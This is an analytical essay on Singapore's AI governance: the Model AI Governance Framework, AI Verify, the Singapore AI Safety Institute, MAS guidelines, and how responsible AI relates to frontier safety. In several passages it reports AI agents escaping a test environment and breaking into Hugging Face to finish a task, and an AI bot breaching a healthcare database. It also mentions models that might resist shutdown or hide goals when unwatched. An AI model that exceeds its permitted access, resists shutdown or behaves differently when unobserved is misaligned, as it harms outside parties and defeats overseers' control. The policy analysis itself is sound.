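# Singapore's responsible-AI governance and its role in frontier AI safety research

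## Responsible AI, frontier safety and the Singapore bodies that deal with them

Singapore's government has published guidance on the use of artificial intelligence since 2018, most of it for companies. The best-known examples are the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework (2019) and a testing toolkit called AI Verify (2022). More recently, the government has also addressed the dangers of the most capable AI systems. It hosted the International Scientific Exchange, a meeting of AI safety researchers, in April 2025 and May 2026. The reports from those meetings, called the Singapore Consensus, identify the technical problems that most need research. In September 2026, the foreign minister proposed exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards.

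People in the field use "responsible AI" for the work with companies and "frontier safety" for the work on the most capable systems. It is less clear how the two fit together in Singapore. They could be parts of one policy, or the government could be sending one message to business and another to scientists and diplomats. Both could also serve a small state's interest in being useful to larger ones, in which case it hardly matters which is the "real" policy. Telling these possibilities apart takes some care, because the two camps often mean different things by "safety", "testing" and "trust".

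### A loan-scoring model and an agent with internet access

Responsible AI is the principle that organisations using AI should make it fair, explainable, accountable and subject to human oversight. Frontier safety is research and policy on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Severe risks are those whose harm would be very large in scale or beyond repair, such as weapons misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it.

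The contrast is easier to see with two examples, a model that a bank uses to score loan applications and a general-purpose AI agent with internet access. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps, using tools, with little human oversight.

The risk with the loan model is that it turns down people it should have accepted. Singapore's data-protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), listed unintended discrimination among the risks of AI in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the second edition of a 2019 document. The framework also gave the processing of loan applications as an example of how companies use AI in the back office. In guidelines of 7 October 2026, the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said banks should pay greater attention to AI in credit decisions that could unfairly deny someone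 a financial service, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). A biased model at a large bank can repeat its error thousands of times, but the bank can find the error, reopen the applications and compensate the applicants.

An agent can harm people who have never dealt with its owner. In July 2026 the American AI company OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software, to complete a task. OpenAI had not intended the attack. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* also reports that an OpenAI bot breached an Australian healthcare database in June, which the Australian prime minister disclosed only in September. Neither breach was a severe harm in the sense above. They matter for frontier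 safety because the agents acted outside their instructions, and a more capable agent might do so where nobody can repair the damage. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, warned in its draft share prospectus that advanced models could "resist shutdown" and pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weaker evidence than the breaches. Singapore's experience was milder. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (6 October 2026) mentions no reported attack by an unsupervised agent on the country's government agencies.

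The bank is responsible for the loan model. The PDPC wrote in 2020 that organisations are responsible for the quality and safety of their products whether or not they use AI. MAS also applies this rule to software bought from others, saying that financial institutions "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver". The rule is workable because the bank chose the model's purpose, knows its customers and can switch the model off.

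A company that deploys a general-purpose agent may know little about what the agent can do. Advocates of frontier safety therefore want developers to carry more of the burden and governments to supervise them. Singapore took this position in September 2026, when it joined some 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation, as reported in The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Developers do not accept the burden without conditions. At a cybersecurity conference in Singapore that October, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific, was asked who should take more responsibility when attackers exploit an AI system. He replied that it depends on the facts, such as whether the deployer used the system as intended.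 Anthropic has an obvious interest in that answer, but it is hard to dismiss, because a company that gives an agent its passwords and leaves it unattended has contributed to the outcome.

The loan model and the agent also differ in what has to be examined. Examiners of the loan model look at one deployed product in its setting, which includes the data, the applicants and the staff who can overrule a score. MAS accordingly expects each institution to keep an inventory of its AI, with the approved uses and the people accountable. The agent has no single setting, so examiners have to find out what the underlying model can do at all, preferably before release. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said when the company opened its Singapore office in October 2026 that "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are" when it trains a new model. A firm that wants to use such a model needs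 both kinds of examination. Gracie Lin, a regional chief executive of the crypto exchange OKX, argued at the cybersecurity conference that firms should not redo the developers' tests, but should get enough access to test a model for their own use.

The bank can check the loan model for bias, have staff review its decisions and apply stricter controls where customers have more to lose. If a supplier's model stays too risky, MAS would have the bank consider limiting, suspending or replacing it, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). But nobody in Singapore can suspend an agent that a company runs from California, so the usual proposals for such systems aim to act earlier, through tests of dangerous capabilities before release, research on controlling them, prompt incident reporting and agreements between states.

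Governments disagree about that last item. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, told the conference that the world needed minimum standards for AI testing and certified independent auditors. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said the same day that he wanted willing partners to handle the new security problems without waiting for international institutions.

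Both approaches use assurance, which means testing a system and checking procedures to determine whether it performs as intended. Assurance is much easier for the loan model because the bank can write down what it intends the model to do.

Some cases involve both responsible AI and frontier safety. A bank can deploy a general-purpose agent, for example, and MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance that would require. The government's work on identifying agents also involves both. On 4 November 2026 Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament about a project to adapt the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that companies could verify which agent they are dealing with. The findings will help the government decide whether it needs a national registry. Its technology agency, GovTech, is also building an internal register of the agents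 that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. Naming a responsible officer is an ordinary responsible-AI measure, but here officials are applying it to the kind of system that frontier-safety researchers study.

### Who does what in Singapore

Most of these bodies answer to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which is responsible for digital development in the economy, government, security and society, according to MDDI's *Our purpose*. The government created the ministry in July 2024 by restructuring the former Ministry of Communications and Information, as Lingua Sinica notes, so older documents are signed by a minister with a different title. MDDI oversees GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency, which protects the country's networks.

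The most important agency in this area is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board (a public body with its own founding Act). The government formed it in October 2016 from two older authorities, and MDDI says it both develops and regulates the infocomm and media sectors. IMDA is responsible for the Model Framework, including the later versions for generative AI and AI agents, as well as AI Verify and the secretariat of the Singapore Consensus.

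The PDPC, whose name is on the early editions of the Model Framework, is legally the same body as IMDA. The commission dates from 2013 and enforces the Personal Data Protection Act 2012. Section 5 of that Act designates IMDA as the commission, and IMDA (2024) quoted the clause when it applied to renew its role in an international privacy scheme. IMDA keeps separate branding and dedicated staff for the work it does under its own name, but the two share senior leadership. Denise Wong, the commissioner since 1 April 2026, is also an assistant chief executive of IMDA, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). She helps to run the IMDA group in charge of AI and data innovation as well as the PDPC (IMDA, *Data Innovation & Protection*). Agreement between a PDPC framework and an IMDA toolkit is therefore not evidence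 that two agencies reached the same view independently.

The AI Verify Foundation is not an outside voice either. Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced its launch on 7 June 2023, according to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). It is meant to bring together companies and open-source developers around tools for testing AI. AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* refers to "a neutral platform" but also describes the foundation as a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns. Its premier members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IMDA itself, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. "Neutral" can therefore reasonably mean open to competing firms, but not independent of the government or the industry.

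Of the Singapore bodies, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) has the name closest to frontier safety. IMDA gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, on 22 May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre's *About Us* confirms that the centre, which is hosted by Nanyang Technological University (NTU), houses the institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes how the work is divided with IMDA. IMDA is the "overall government agency", which develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and their institutes, while the centre at NTU leads the technical work with IMDA as a partner.

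The AISI's funding and research are broader than its name might suggest. The centre is funded by a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation that began in October 2022, more than a year and a half before it became the AISI. The grant pays for research on "trust technologies" in general, including data sharing, so it doesn't show how much Singapore spends on severe risks. The institute also defines safety broadly. Besides testing AI models, it studies matters such as emotional dependency on AI, which have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

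MAS, the central bank and financial supervisor, is separate from these bodies. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong chairs it. In November 2018, two months before IMDA's first Model Framework, MAS published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI. The loan-scoring model falls most naturally under MAS, but MAS also deals with frontier AI. In July 2026, it and the Association of Banks in Singapore set up a taskforce on the cyber risks that frontier models pose to banks.

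Other parts of the government have become involved more recently. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan took the idea of a convention to the UN General Assembly. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, has asked AI companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. MDDI, rather than IMDA, signed the October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, which covers model evaluation, incident response and AI adoption. There is also a National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, which the government created in the 2026 budget to drive the use of AI in key sectors, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026).

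IMDA writes the guidance for companies, owns the foundation behind the testing tools and represents the safety institute abroad. This makes a single policy feasible, but it is weaker evidence that one exists, because the same office could just as easily prepare one paper for banks and an unrelated one for a scientific meeting. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* does describe a connection, in which the AISI is to provide "science-based input to our work in AI governance". If it does, the institute's findings should appear in what IMDA asks of companies.

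### Main dates, 2018 to 2026

Singapore continued its earlier work on responsible AI as it took up frontier safety. The Digital Trust Centre's *News & Events* lists the designation of the AISI and the final Model Framework for generative AI eight days apart in May 2024. Eleven months later, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments attended the first International Scientific Exchange, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*. In October 2026, MAS issued its guidelines for banks six days before MDDI and Anthropic signed their agreement.

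| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2018 | MAS publishes principles for financial firms that use AI |
| 23 January 2019 | Singapore releases the first Model Framework at Davos |
| May 2022 | IMDA and the PDPC launch AI Verify as a pilot |
| 7 June 2023 | Josephine Teo announces the AI Verify Foundation |
| 22 May 2024 | IMDA designates the Digital Trust Centre as the Singapore AISI |
| 30 May 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre reports the final Model Framework for generative AI |
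| 26 April 2025 | Researchers and officials meet for the first International Scientific Exchange |
| May 2026 | Singapore hosts the second International Scientific Exchange |
| September 2026 | Singapore joins the declaration on frontier models and proposes exploring a UN convention |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues guidelines on AI risk, which take effect in phases from October 2027 |
| 13 October 2026 | MDDI and Anthropic sign an agreement on AI safety and adoption |
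| 4 November 2026 | Jasmin Lau tells Parliament that the government is assessing the need for a registry of AI agents |

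## Three readings of Singapore's policy

IMDA's double role can be read in three ways. Singapore may be running a single programme, giving companies and scientists separate messages, or mainly trying to be a useful host. Its officials argue that there is a single programme, and several scholars and journalists stress the benefits of hosting. Apparently no named critic has argued in print that there are two messages, but the record gives some reason to take the idea seriously.

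### One programme, with trust as the link

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on an OECD website, IMDA officials argue for a single programme and call trustworthy AI "a prerequisite for long-term adoption and success". The reasoning is that people will not rely on AI for anything important unless they trust it, and they have good reason to trust it only if someone can show it is safe. Nobody can yet show this reliably for the most capable systems, so researchers have to work out how.

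The two kinds of work overlap in testing. The Consensus sorts safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. To assess risks, the officials want more precise and repeatable measurements and better ways for outside auditors to check results. A bank that tests a loan-scoring model needs these as much as an institute that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If the officials are right, the scientists who met in Singapore are working on problems that companies using AI Verify already have or soon will have.

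The officials present their regional work, together with the Consensus, as one effort to build trust. Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which has issued guides on AI ethics for companies. Singapore also organised a regional challenge in which experts tested advanced models in local languages and against local values.

*Governing AI* (2025), an article in the Singapore public service journal Ethos, makes much the same argument. It rejects the idea of having to choose between innovation and safety, and says that the Singapore AISI's research is "leveraging Singapore's work in AI evaluation and testing". If so, responsible AI would contribute to frontier safety as well as benefit from it.

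Even the scientists' report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), includes the argument from adoption. Its abstract says that a trusted ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". This argument is unusual in the abstract of a safety research agenda, and it fits the one-programme reading well. However, it is not independent support for that reading, because two of the co-authors listed in Bengio (2025), Denise Wong and Vanessa Wilfred, work for IMDA. Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore* gives Wilfred's job title there as deputy director for "AI Governance and Safety".

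Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, offers better support. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, he argues that evidence of safety can partly substitute for a general AI law, which Singapore does not have. He says firms and public agencies will put AI into important systems once they can see how it was tested, and regulators can learn which tests work before making any compulsory. Lim wrote as an outsider in August 2026, and he also describes where the model stops working.

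The link between trust and safety is weak because customers can trust an unsafe system or distrust a safe one. A government that mainly wants adoption may therefore find it cheaper to reassure customers than to pay for safety research. Anthony Tung, a professor at the National University of Singapore, notes in The Business Times' *As AI firms call for accountability and limits, an opportunity beckons* that accreditation under the AI Verify Foundation's programme for testers shows only that a tester is competent and "does not establish that an AI system is safe". Customers who see the accreditation may mistake it for evidence that the system is safe.

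It is also unclear why a company in Singapore that wants a better chatbot should care about severe risks. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, answers with an analogy to aviation in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). She says that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but could not run a thriving air hub without caring how aircraft are built and maintained. The analogy holds in part, because a crash abroad can frighten passengers everywhere, and an AI disaster abroad would probably frighten Singapore's banks. But airlines must follow safety rules, whereas the Model Framework and AI Verify are voluntary. Teo accepts that understanding the risks will often have to lead to standards, regulations and laws.

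### Different messages for different audiences

On the two-message reading, Singapore tells companies to adopt AI and follow good practice voluntarily, while it talks to scientists and foreign governments about severe risk. The record suggests this hypothesis, but anyone who holds it has to argue for it from what ministers have said and done.

On 26 September 2026, the foreign minister warned the UN about loss of control and biological weapons (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Eleven days later Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that firms should not be paralysed by doomsday narratives (The Straits Times, *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*). The statements contrast sharply, but both can be true, because a firm can take a risk seriously without being paralysed by it.

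Singapore's positions on what to require of developers are harder to reconcile. In September it joined the declaration that called for binding international oversight of frontier models. On 6 October Teo told Parliament that Singapore does not require developers to give the government access to their models. According to CNA, she said that access alone does not give a complete picture of the risks and that a rigid requirement could lead companies to share less. Both points are reasonable, but a developer could use the second to argue against any binding oversight.

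At an international panel in February 2026, Teo recommended that ASEAN begin with "near and present dangers", such as abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks. She said she would risk losing her colleagues' attention if the discussion felt too theoretical. This is a sensible way to start cooperation. Two messages could also develop this way without any intention to mislead, because each official would talk about whatever the audience already worried about.

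Manoj Harjani comes closest to being a published critic. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), he doubted that existing laws and voluntary guidelines were enough for the more serious risks. He thought discussions of AI governance focused too much on unintended bias and too little on deliberate misuse. He also observed that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He criticises the government for leaving something out, but does not accuse it of telling scientists one thing and companies another.

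His argument is now partly out of date. In the same parliamentary answer of October 2026, Teo said the government neither dismisses "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks nor assumes that they will happen. This is the best single piece of evidence against the two-message reading, because the government was speaking about severe risk at home and in public, where any company in Singapore could read it.

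A difference in emphasis is therefore not enough to establish two messages, since different audiences can need different wording. Singapore would be sending two messages if its guidance left out a severe risk that companies could help prevent while its officials called that risk urgent abroad, or if it kept asking other states to accept duties that it refused to impose itself.

### Hosting as national interest

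Singapore builds no frontier models, and Lim points out that a small, open economy cannot use its own laws to change how others build them. Singapore can offer a meeting place for scientists from rival countries, a competent secretariat, and banks and hospitals where developers can try out their systems. In return it can expect investment, early information and a place in discussions that larger states might otherwise hold without it. It benefits from hosting these discussions whether they focus on trust in AI or on the risk of extinction.

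Officials are fairly open about this interest. The 2023 national AI strategy, quoted in Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics*, describes being an international partner on AI innovation and governance as "important for sustaining our international position as a trusted hub". The Ethos article ends with a call for public officers to "win friends and partners for Singapore on AI". Tan compared the country's prospects in AI to its rise as a financial centre, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

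In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) apply the same explanation to Singapore's older work with companies. They describe the launch of the first Model Framework at Davos as a statement that Singapore was "open for business" but would insist on some minimum standards. They also attribute Singapore's preference for voluntary rules partly, and possibly largely, to its position between the great powers, though they do not analyse that claim in detail.

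The director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law goes further in *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a reply to Harjani in Issues in Science and Technology. The director argues that light regulation is "a political and economic settlement" that helps capital and technology flow through Singapore, when the state could have governed those flows more directly. Allen was the centre's director when *Governing intelligence* appeared, so the two pieces are probably by the same scholar and should not count as two independent opinions.

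Other observers approve of Singapore's role as host. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) credits the country, as a neutral hub, with keeping safety on the agenda while global attention shifted between opportunity and risk. Concordia AI's July 2025 report on AI safety in Singapore uses the country to show that small states can help shape safety norms. When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, an opinion piece in The Business Times, *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, proposed Singapore as a "convenor and testbed" for checking that companies keep agreements to slow development.

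The hosting reading explains a good deal, but examples alone cannot confirm it, because almost anything a trading hub does is useful to somebody. Safety work can also be both self-interested and sincere. For example, on 28 October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that countries and companies could learn from one another's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot would give Singapore a useful role, and it might also prevent accidents.

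The reading can be tested only where usefulness and safety conflict. Suppose the Singapore AISI found a serious fault in a model from a company that Singapore wanted to attract. Officials who put usefulness first would keep the finding quiet to protect the relationship with the company, while officials who put safety first would warn other users even though this would damage the relationship.

### Are responsible AI and frontier safety compatible?

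The one-programme reading can be right only if responsible AI and frontier safety are compatible. Researchers have argued for years about whether they are, using the terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which correspond roughly to the two approaches.

AI ethics and safety researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort papers and authors into ethics, safety or a mixture, and then mapped co-authorship. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. However, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, so the separation is less complete than it appears from the collaboration figures.

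Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at how researchers in each field wrote about the other. They had a language model grade 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field. Someone who studies bias in loan scoring may have no reason to discuss rogue agents. The result is therefore good evidence that the two fields work separately, but only weak evidence that they are hostile to each other.

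People who think the approaches are compatible often point to shared methods. Ethics researchers want institutions to make automated decisions understandable to the people affected, and safety researchers try to understand how models work internally. Roytburg and Miller treat these as two responses to the same opacity. They also see a shared problem in holding institutions accountable and supervising systems too complex for a person to check. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

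The reply is that similar words can describe different tasks. A rejected borrower wants to know why the bank turned her down and what she could change. A researcher who suspects an agent has hidden goals wants to know what it will do when nobody is watching, and a list of the factors behind a credit score doesn't help with that. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the two communities had the same goals but different methods, which is nearly the reverse of the argument. Shared methods are most plausible for basic work, such as making a test repeatable, and less so for designing particular tests.

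The main argument against compatibility is that the two camps compete for attention and money. Critics of AI safety say that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent and funding away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Another interviewed expert said of a conference for both camps that "the safety groups have money and presence". Engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

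But AI safety and AI ethics research can each grow without shrinking the other. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 purely ethics papers and 2,874 purely safety papers, so safety has not pushed ethics out of the conferences, though these counts don't measure funding. In Singapore, the S$50 million grant for trust technologies can pay for both kinds of research. Officials' time is harder to share. The Ethos article acknowledges that "MDDI and IMDA cannot be everywhere at once", and staff preparing a scientific meeting have less time to help small firms test their products.

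The last argument, about who is responsible, is the hardest to answer. Singapore's system relies mainly on deployers, but Lim warns that a failure in the underlying model, or a cheap attack from abroad, may involve no deployer in Singapore. Better guidance for deployers such as banks would therefore do little about either problem.

Part of the answer is that deployers can pass demands on to developers. Lim expects procurement and insurance to turn some voluntary frameworks into requirements in practice. He adds that Singapore can impose codes and reporting duties on designated providers of cloud and other outsourced infrastructure, wherever they host the service. But neither measure would stop an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. Lim leaves such cases to the cyber and security agencies or to future laws. His argument shows that responsible AI is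 not enough by itself, but gives no reason to think it obstructs frontier safety. Tung would join the two more closely. He wants one institute to cover software safety, cybersecurity and AI safety, because incidents increasingly involve all three.

None of these arguments means a government has to choose between the two policies, but it can still pursue both without connecting them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share venues and divide up the work without asking how the parts interact. Each group can then use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover". They prefer what they call critical bridging, in which the groups define problems together, design joint evaluations and state openly where they still disagree. The one-programme reading holds only if Singapore does something close to bridging, while a shared office would be enough for the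 other two readings.

### What to expect under each reading

The table lists the evidence to expect if each reading were right. Some of it would fit more than one reading. Speeches are the weakest evidence, since a minister can mention trust for almost any reason. Law and spending are better evidence because they require the government to give something up.

| Evidence | If there is one programme | If there are two messages | If hosting is the main purpose |
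|---|---|---|---|
| Framework texts | Company guidance covers the severe risks that firms can help to prevent, and new editions use safety research | Company guidance keeps to fairness, accountability and adoption, while severe risks appear in texts for scientists and diplomats | Guidance stays close to foreign frameworks, and severe risks appear when important partners want them |
| Tests | AI Verify and the Singapore AISI share methods, and the institute's findings change what companies test | Companies test for bias and reliability, the institute tests for severe risks, and little passes between them | Singapore offers tests that partners lack, such as tests in regional languages, and often runs them jointly |
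| Singapore Consensus | The priorities include problems that deployers face, and IMDA acts on them | The report concentrates on severe risks and has no effect on company guidance | The wording is broad enough for rivals to accept, and attendance matters more than follow-up |
| Speeches | All audiences hear about the same risks, in different detail | Severe risks are prominent at the UN and minor or absent before business | Ministers stress neutrality and Singapore's usefulness to every audience |
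| Law and spending | Domestic rules tighten as evidence of severe risk grows, and money goes to both kinds of work | Singapore asks for binding rules abroad but keeps them voluntary at home, with little money for severe risks | Money goes to meetings, testbeds and partnerships, and the state avoids duties that might drive developers away |
| Influence abroad | Other countries take up the testing methods and the research priorities together | Companies and neighbouring states use the frameworks, scientists use the Consensus, and few use both | Singapore gains invitations, agreements and a role as go-between, even if safety practice elsewhere does not change |

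## Whether the Model AI Governance Framework covers severe risks

The Model Framework only partly covers severe risks. The 2024 version, for generative AI, mentions catastrophic risks but leaves them mostly to researchers and governments. In the 2026 version, for AI agents, IMDA recommends measures to companies mainly to prevent business accidents, such as a wrong payment or a deleted database, but these measures would also help against loss of control. Both versions build on guidance from 2019 and 2020, which dealt mainly with models that make or suggest decisions about customers.

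### The 2019 and 2020 editions

The PDPC adapted the first edition from a June 2018 discussion paper. Several lists of ethical principles for AI already existed, so the PDPC tried to turn the common principles into steps a company could take rather than add another list.

Both editions have the same two guiding principles. Organisations that use AI in decision-making should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI solutions should be "human-centric". The PDPC used this term to mean that designers and deployers should put people's interests first, including their well-being and safety. The second principle is broad enough to include protection from a catastrophe, but the detailed guidance is about much smaller harms.

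The guidance has four areas. Under internal governance, a company decides who is responsible for its AI and how to manage the risks. The PDPC's 2020 illustrations include Mastercard, which has a council of senior staff that reviews high-risk uses. The guidance on human involvement helps a company decide how closely a person should supervise the system. Operations management covers the data and the model, including checks for bias, testing, and monitoring after launch. Stakeholder interaction and communication covers what to tell people. For instance, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if her average debt had been 15% lower.

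In 2019 the PDPC called this last area "customer relationship management". The newer title is broader, but the PDPC still usually had in mind someone the company deals with.

### How closely a person should supervise

The method for setting human involvement is the part of the framework that bears most directly on severe risk. The PDPC distinguishes three approaches:

- With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor might use AI to list possible diagnoses but make the final diagnosis herself.
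- With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them. An online shop's product recommendations work this way.
- With a human over the loop, a person monitors the system and can take over. The PDPC's example is a driver who changes the route that a navigation system has planned.

To choose a level of human oversight, a company rates the probability and severity of harm as low or high, which places its system in one of four cells. The PDPC gives the example of a shop that recommends food to its customers. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop whether errors are rare or common. It should still review that decision regularly. In the 2019 edition, the PDPC wrote that the shop should adjust the model if it found that it kept promoting sugary drinks to the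 same customers.

The PDPC does not prescribe an approach for each cell, and it describes probability and severity as only "two of the more important factors". A footnote added in 2020 lists others: the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is feasible. The advice is firmer for safety-critical systems, where a person should be able to take control or, if that is impossible, shut the system down safely.

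### The loan model and the agent on the same matrix

Suppose a bank's model scores 10,000 loan applications a month and wrongly rejects 2%, or 200. The bank can't observe this number directly, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay, but it can estimate it by having staff re-examine a sample of rejections.

Severity is also fairly easy to judge. In 2019 the PDPC ranked the impact of a loan decision below that of a medical diagnosis. It also noted that a poor credit rating may lead other lenders to refuse the same applicant, but that the applicant can have the decision reversed by providing more evidence of creditworthiness. The bank might therefore let the model decide on small loans while staff monitor the results, and have a loan officer approve every rejected mortgage. This is sensible, and the bank can revise it as it learns more about the model's errors.

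Now suppose the bank gives a general-purpose agent access to the internet and asks it to maintain some software. The agent needs a component from an outside repository it can't access, so it breaks in. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July 2026. The bank would have had trouble applying the matrix to this agent from the start.

The repository and its users are not the bank's customers, and the bank made no decision about the repository. The 2019 matrix covered only people harmed by a decision a company had made about them. The 2020 edition also counts harm to an organisation, but only from a decision about that organisation. Under a literal reading of the matrix, the bank would ignore the break-in, rate the agent as low in severity and leave people out of the loop.

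The PDPC knew that harm could spread further. It warned that markets might become more volatile if investors all followed the same stock-recommendation algorithm, and in 2020 it suggested using the framework for AI with a significant impact on society or the economy. A conscientious bank would therefore count harm to outsiders too, but the matrix does not require this, and the bank has less reason to worry about harm that falls on others.

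The probability is harder to estimate. If the agent performs 100,000 tasks a year and the chance of a break-in is one in a million per task, the bank should expect one break-in every ten years. If the chance is one in a thousand, it should expect 100 a year. These estimates belong on opposite sides of the matrix, and the bank may have no good reason to prefer either.

Testing provides only limited assurance. If the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a break-in, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. That still allows almost 100 break-ins a year. Even this conclusion assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both. The bank would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the underlying model.

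The bank can supervise its loan model lightly at first, count the mistakes and then tighten its controls. This approach is unsafe for a system that could help someone build a weapon, because the first mistake could cause irreversible harm. The 2020 footnote lets a company consider whether harm is reversible but doesn't specify how much weight to give this. Severe risks mostly belong in the cell for low probability and high severity, which the PDPC's food shop example doesn't cover.

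More supervision may not solve the problem either. An agent can take thousands of small steps in a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them or take longer than if she did the work herself. The PDPC saw this difficulty in other systems in 2020, when it wrote that keeping a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless cars. A person over the loop has to notice the break-in before the agent finishes it.

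### What the PDPC set aside

Some of these gaps were deliberate. In paragraph 1.2 of the 2020 edition, the PDPC lists issues the framework does not focus on, including legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on society, such as AI technologies "falling into hands of wrong people". The PDPC calls these issues pertinent and suggests exploring them elsewhere, for instance at a research centre at Singapore Management University. In paragraph 2.11, it says the framework does not address "catastrophic failure due to cyber-attacks on an organisation heavily dependent on AI". Both exclusions were already in the 2019 edition.

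Paragraph 1.2 of the framework excludes misuse, which includes the use of AI to make weapons. Paragraph 2.11 is about attacks on a company, not attacks by an AI system. For example, a hospital might be unable to treat patients because someone has disabled its AI. Neither paragraph mentions loss of control.

The PDPC also had good reasons to keep the scope narrow. The minister's foreword to the 2020 edition cites GPT-2, an early text generator, as an example of rapid progress. GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph but could not hack into computer systems. Companies needed help with loan models and recommendation systems, and a chapter on catastrophic risks would probably have made the document less useful to them. So the exclusions don't show that the government was indifferent to severe risk in 2020. It matters more whether the government revisited them once companies could buy more capable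 systems.

### Generative AI in 2024

AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), written with IMDA, partly covers severe risks. Unlike the earlier editions, it addresses policymakers, researchers and the public as well as companies, and much of it describes what the world still needs to work out.

The framework has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where a text or image came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. The 2020 guidance remains part of the dimension on trusted development and deployment.

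For incident reporting, the framework recommends that AI developers let outsiders report weaknesses in their systems before anything goes wrong. This idea comes from cybersecurity, where the owner of a faulty program typically gets 90 days to fix it. Companies should also have procedures for notifying those who need to know about an incident, who may include the public and the government. The Foundation does not define a "severe AI incident" or set a reporting deadline. For comparison, it cites the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days.

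Incident reporting would help the bank estimate the probability it doesn't know. A single bank may never see its agent break into another system, but a hundred companies that shared their incidents could learn roughly how often it happens. This works best for survivable accidents that happen often enough to count.

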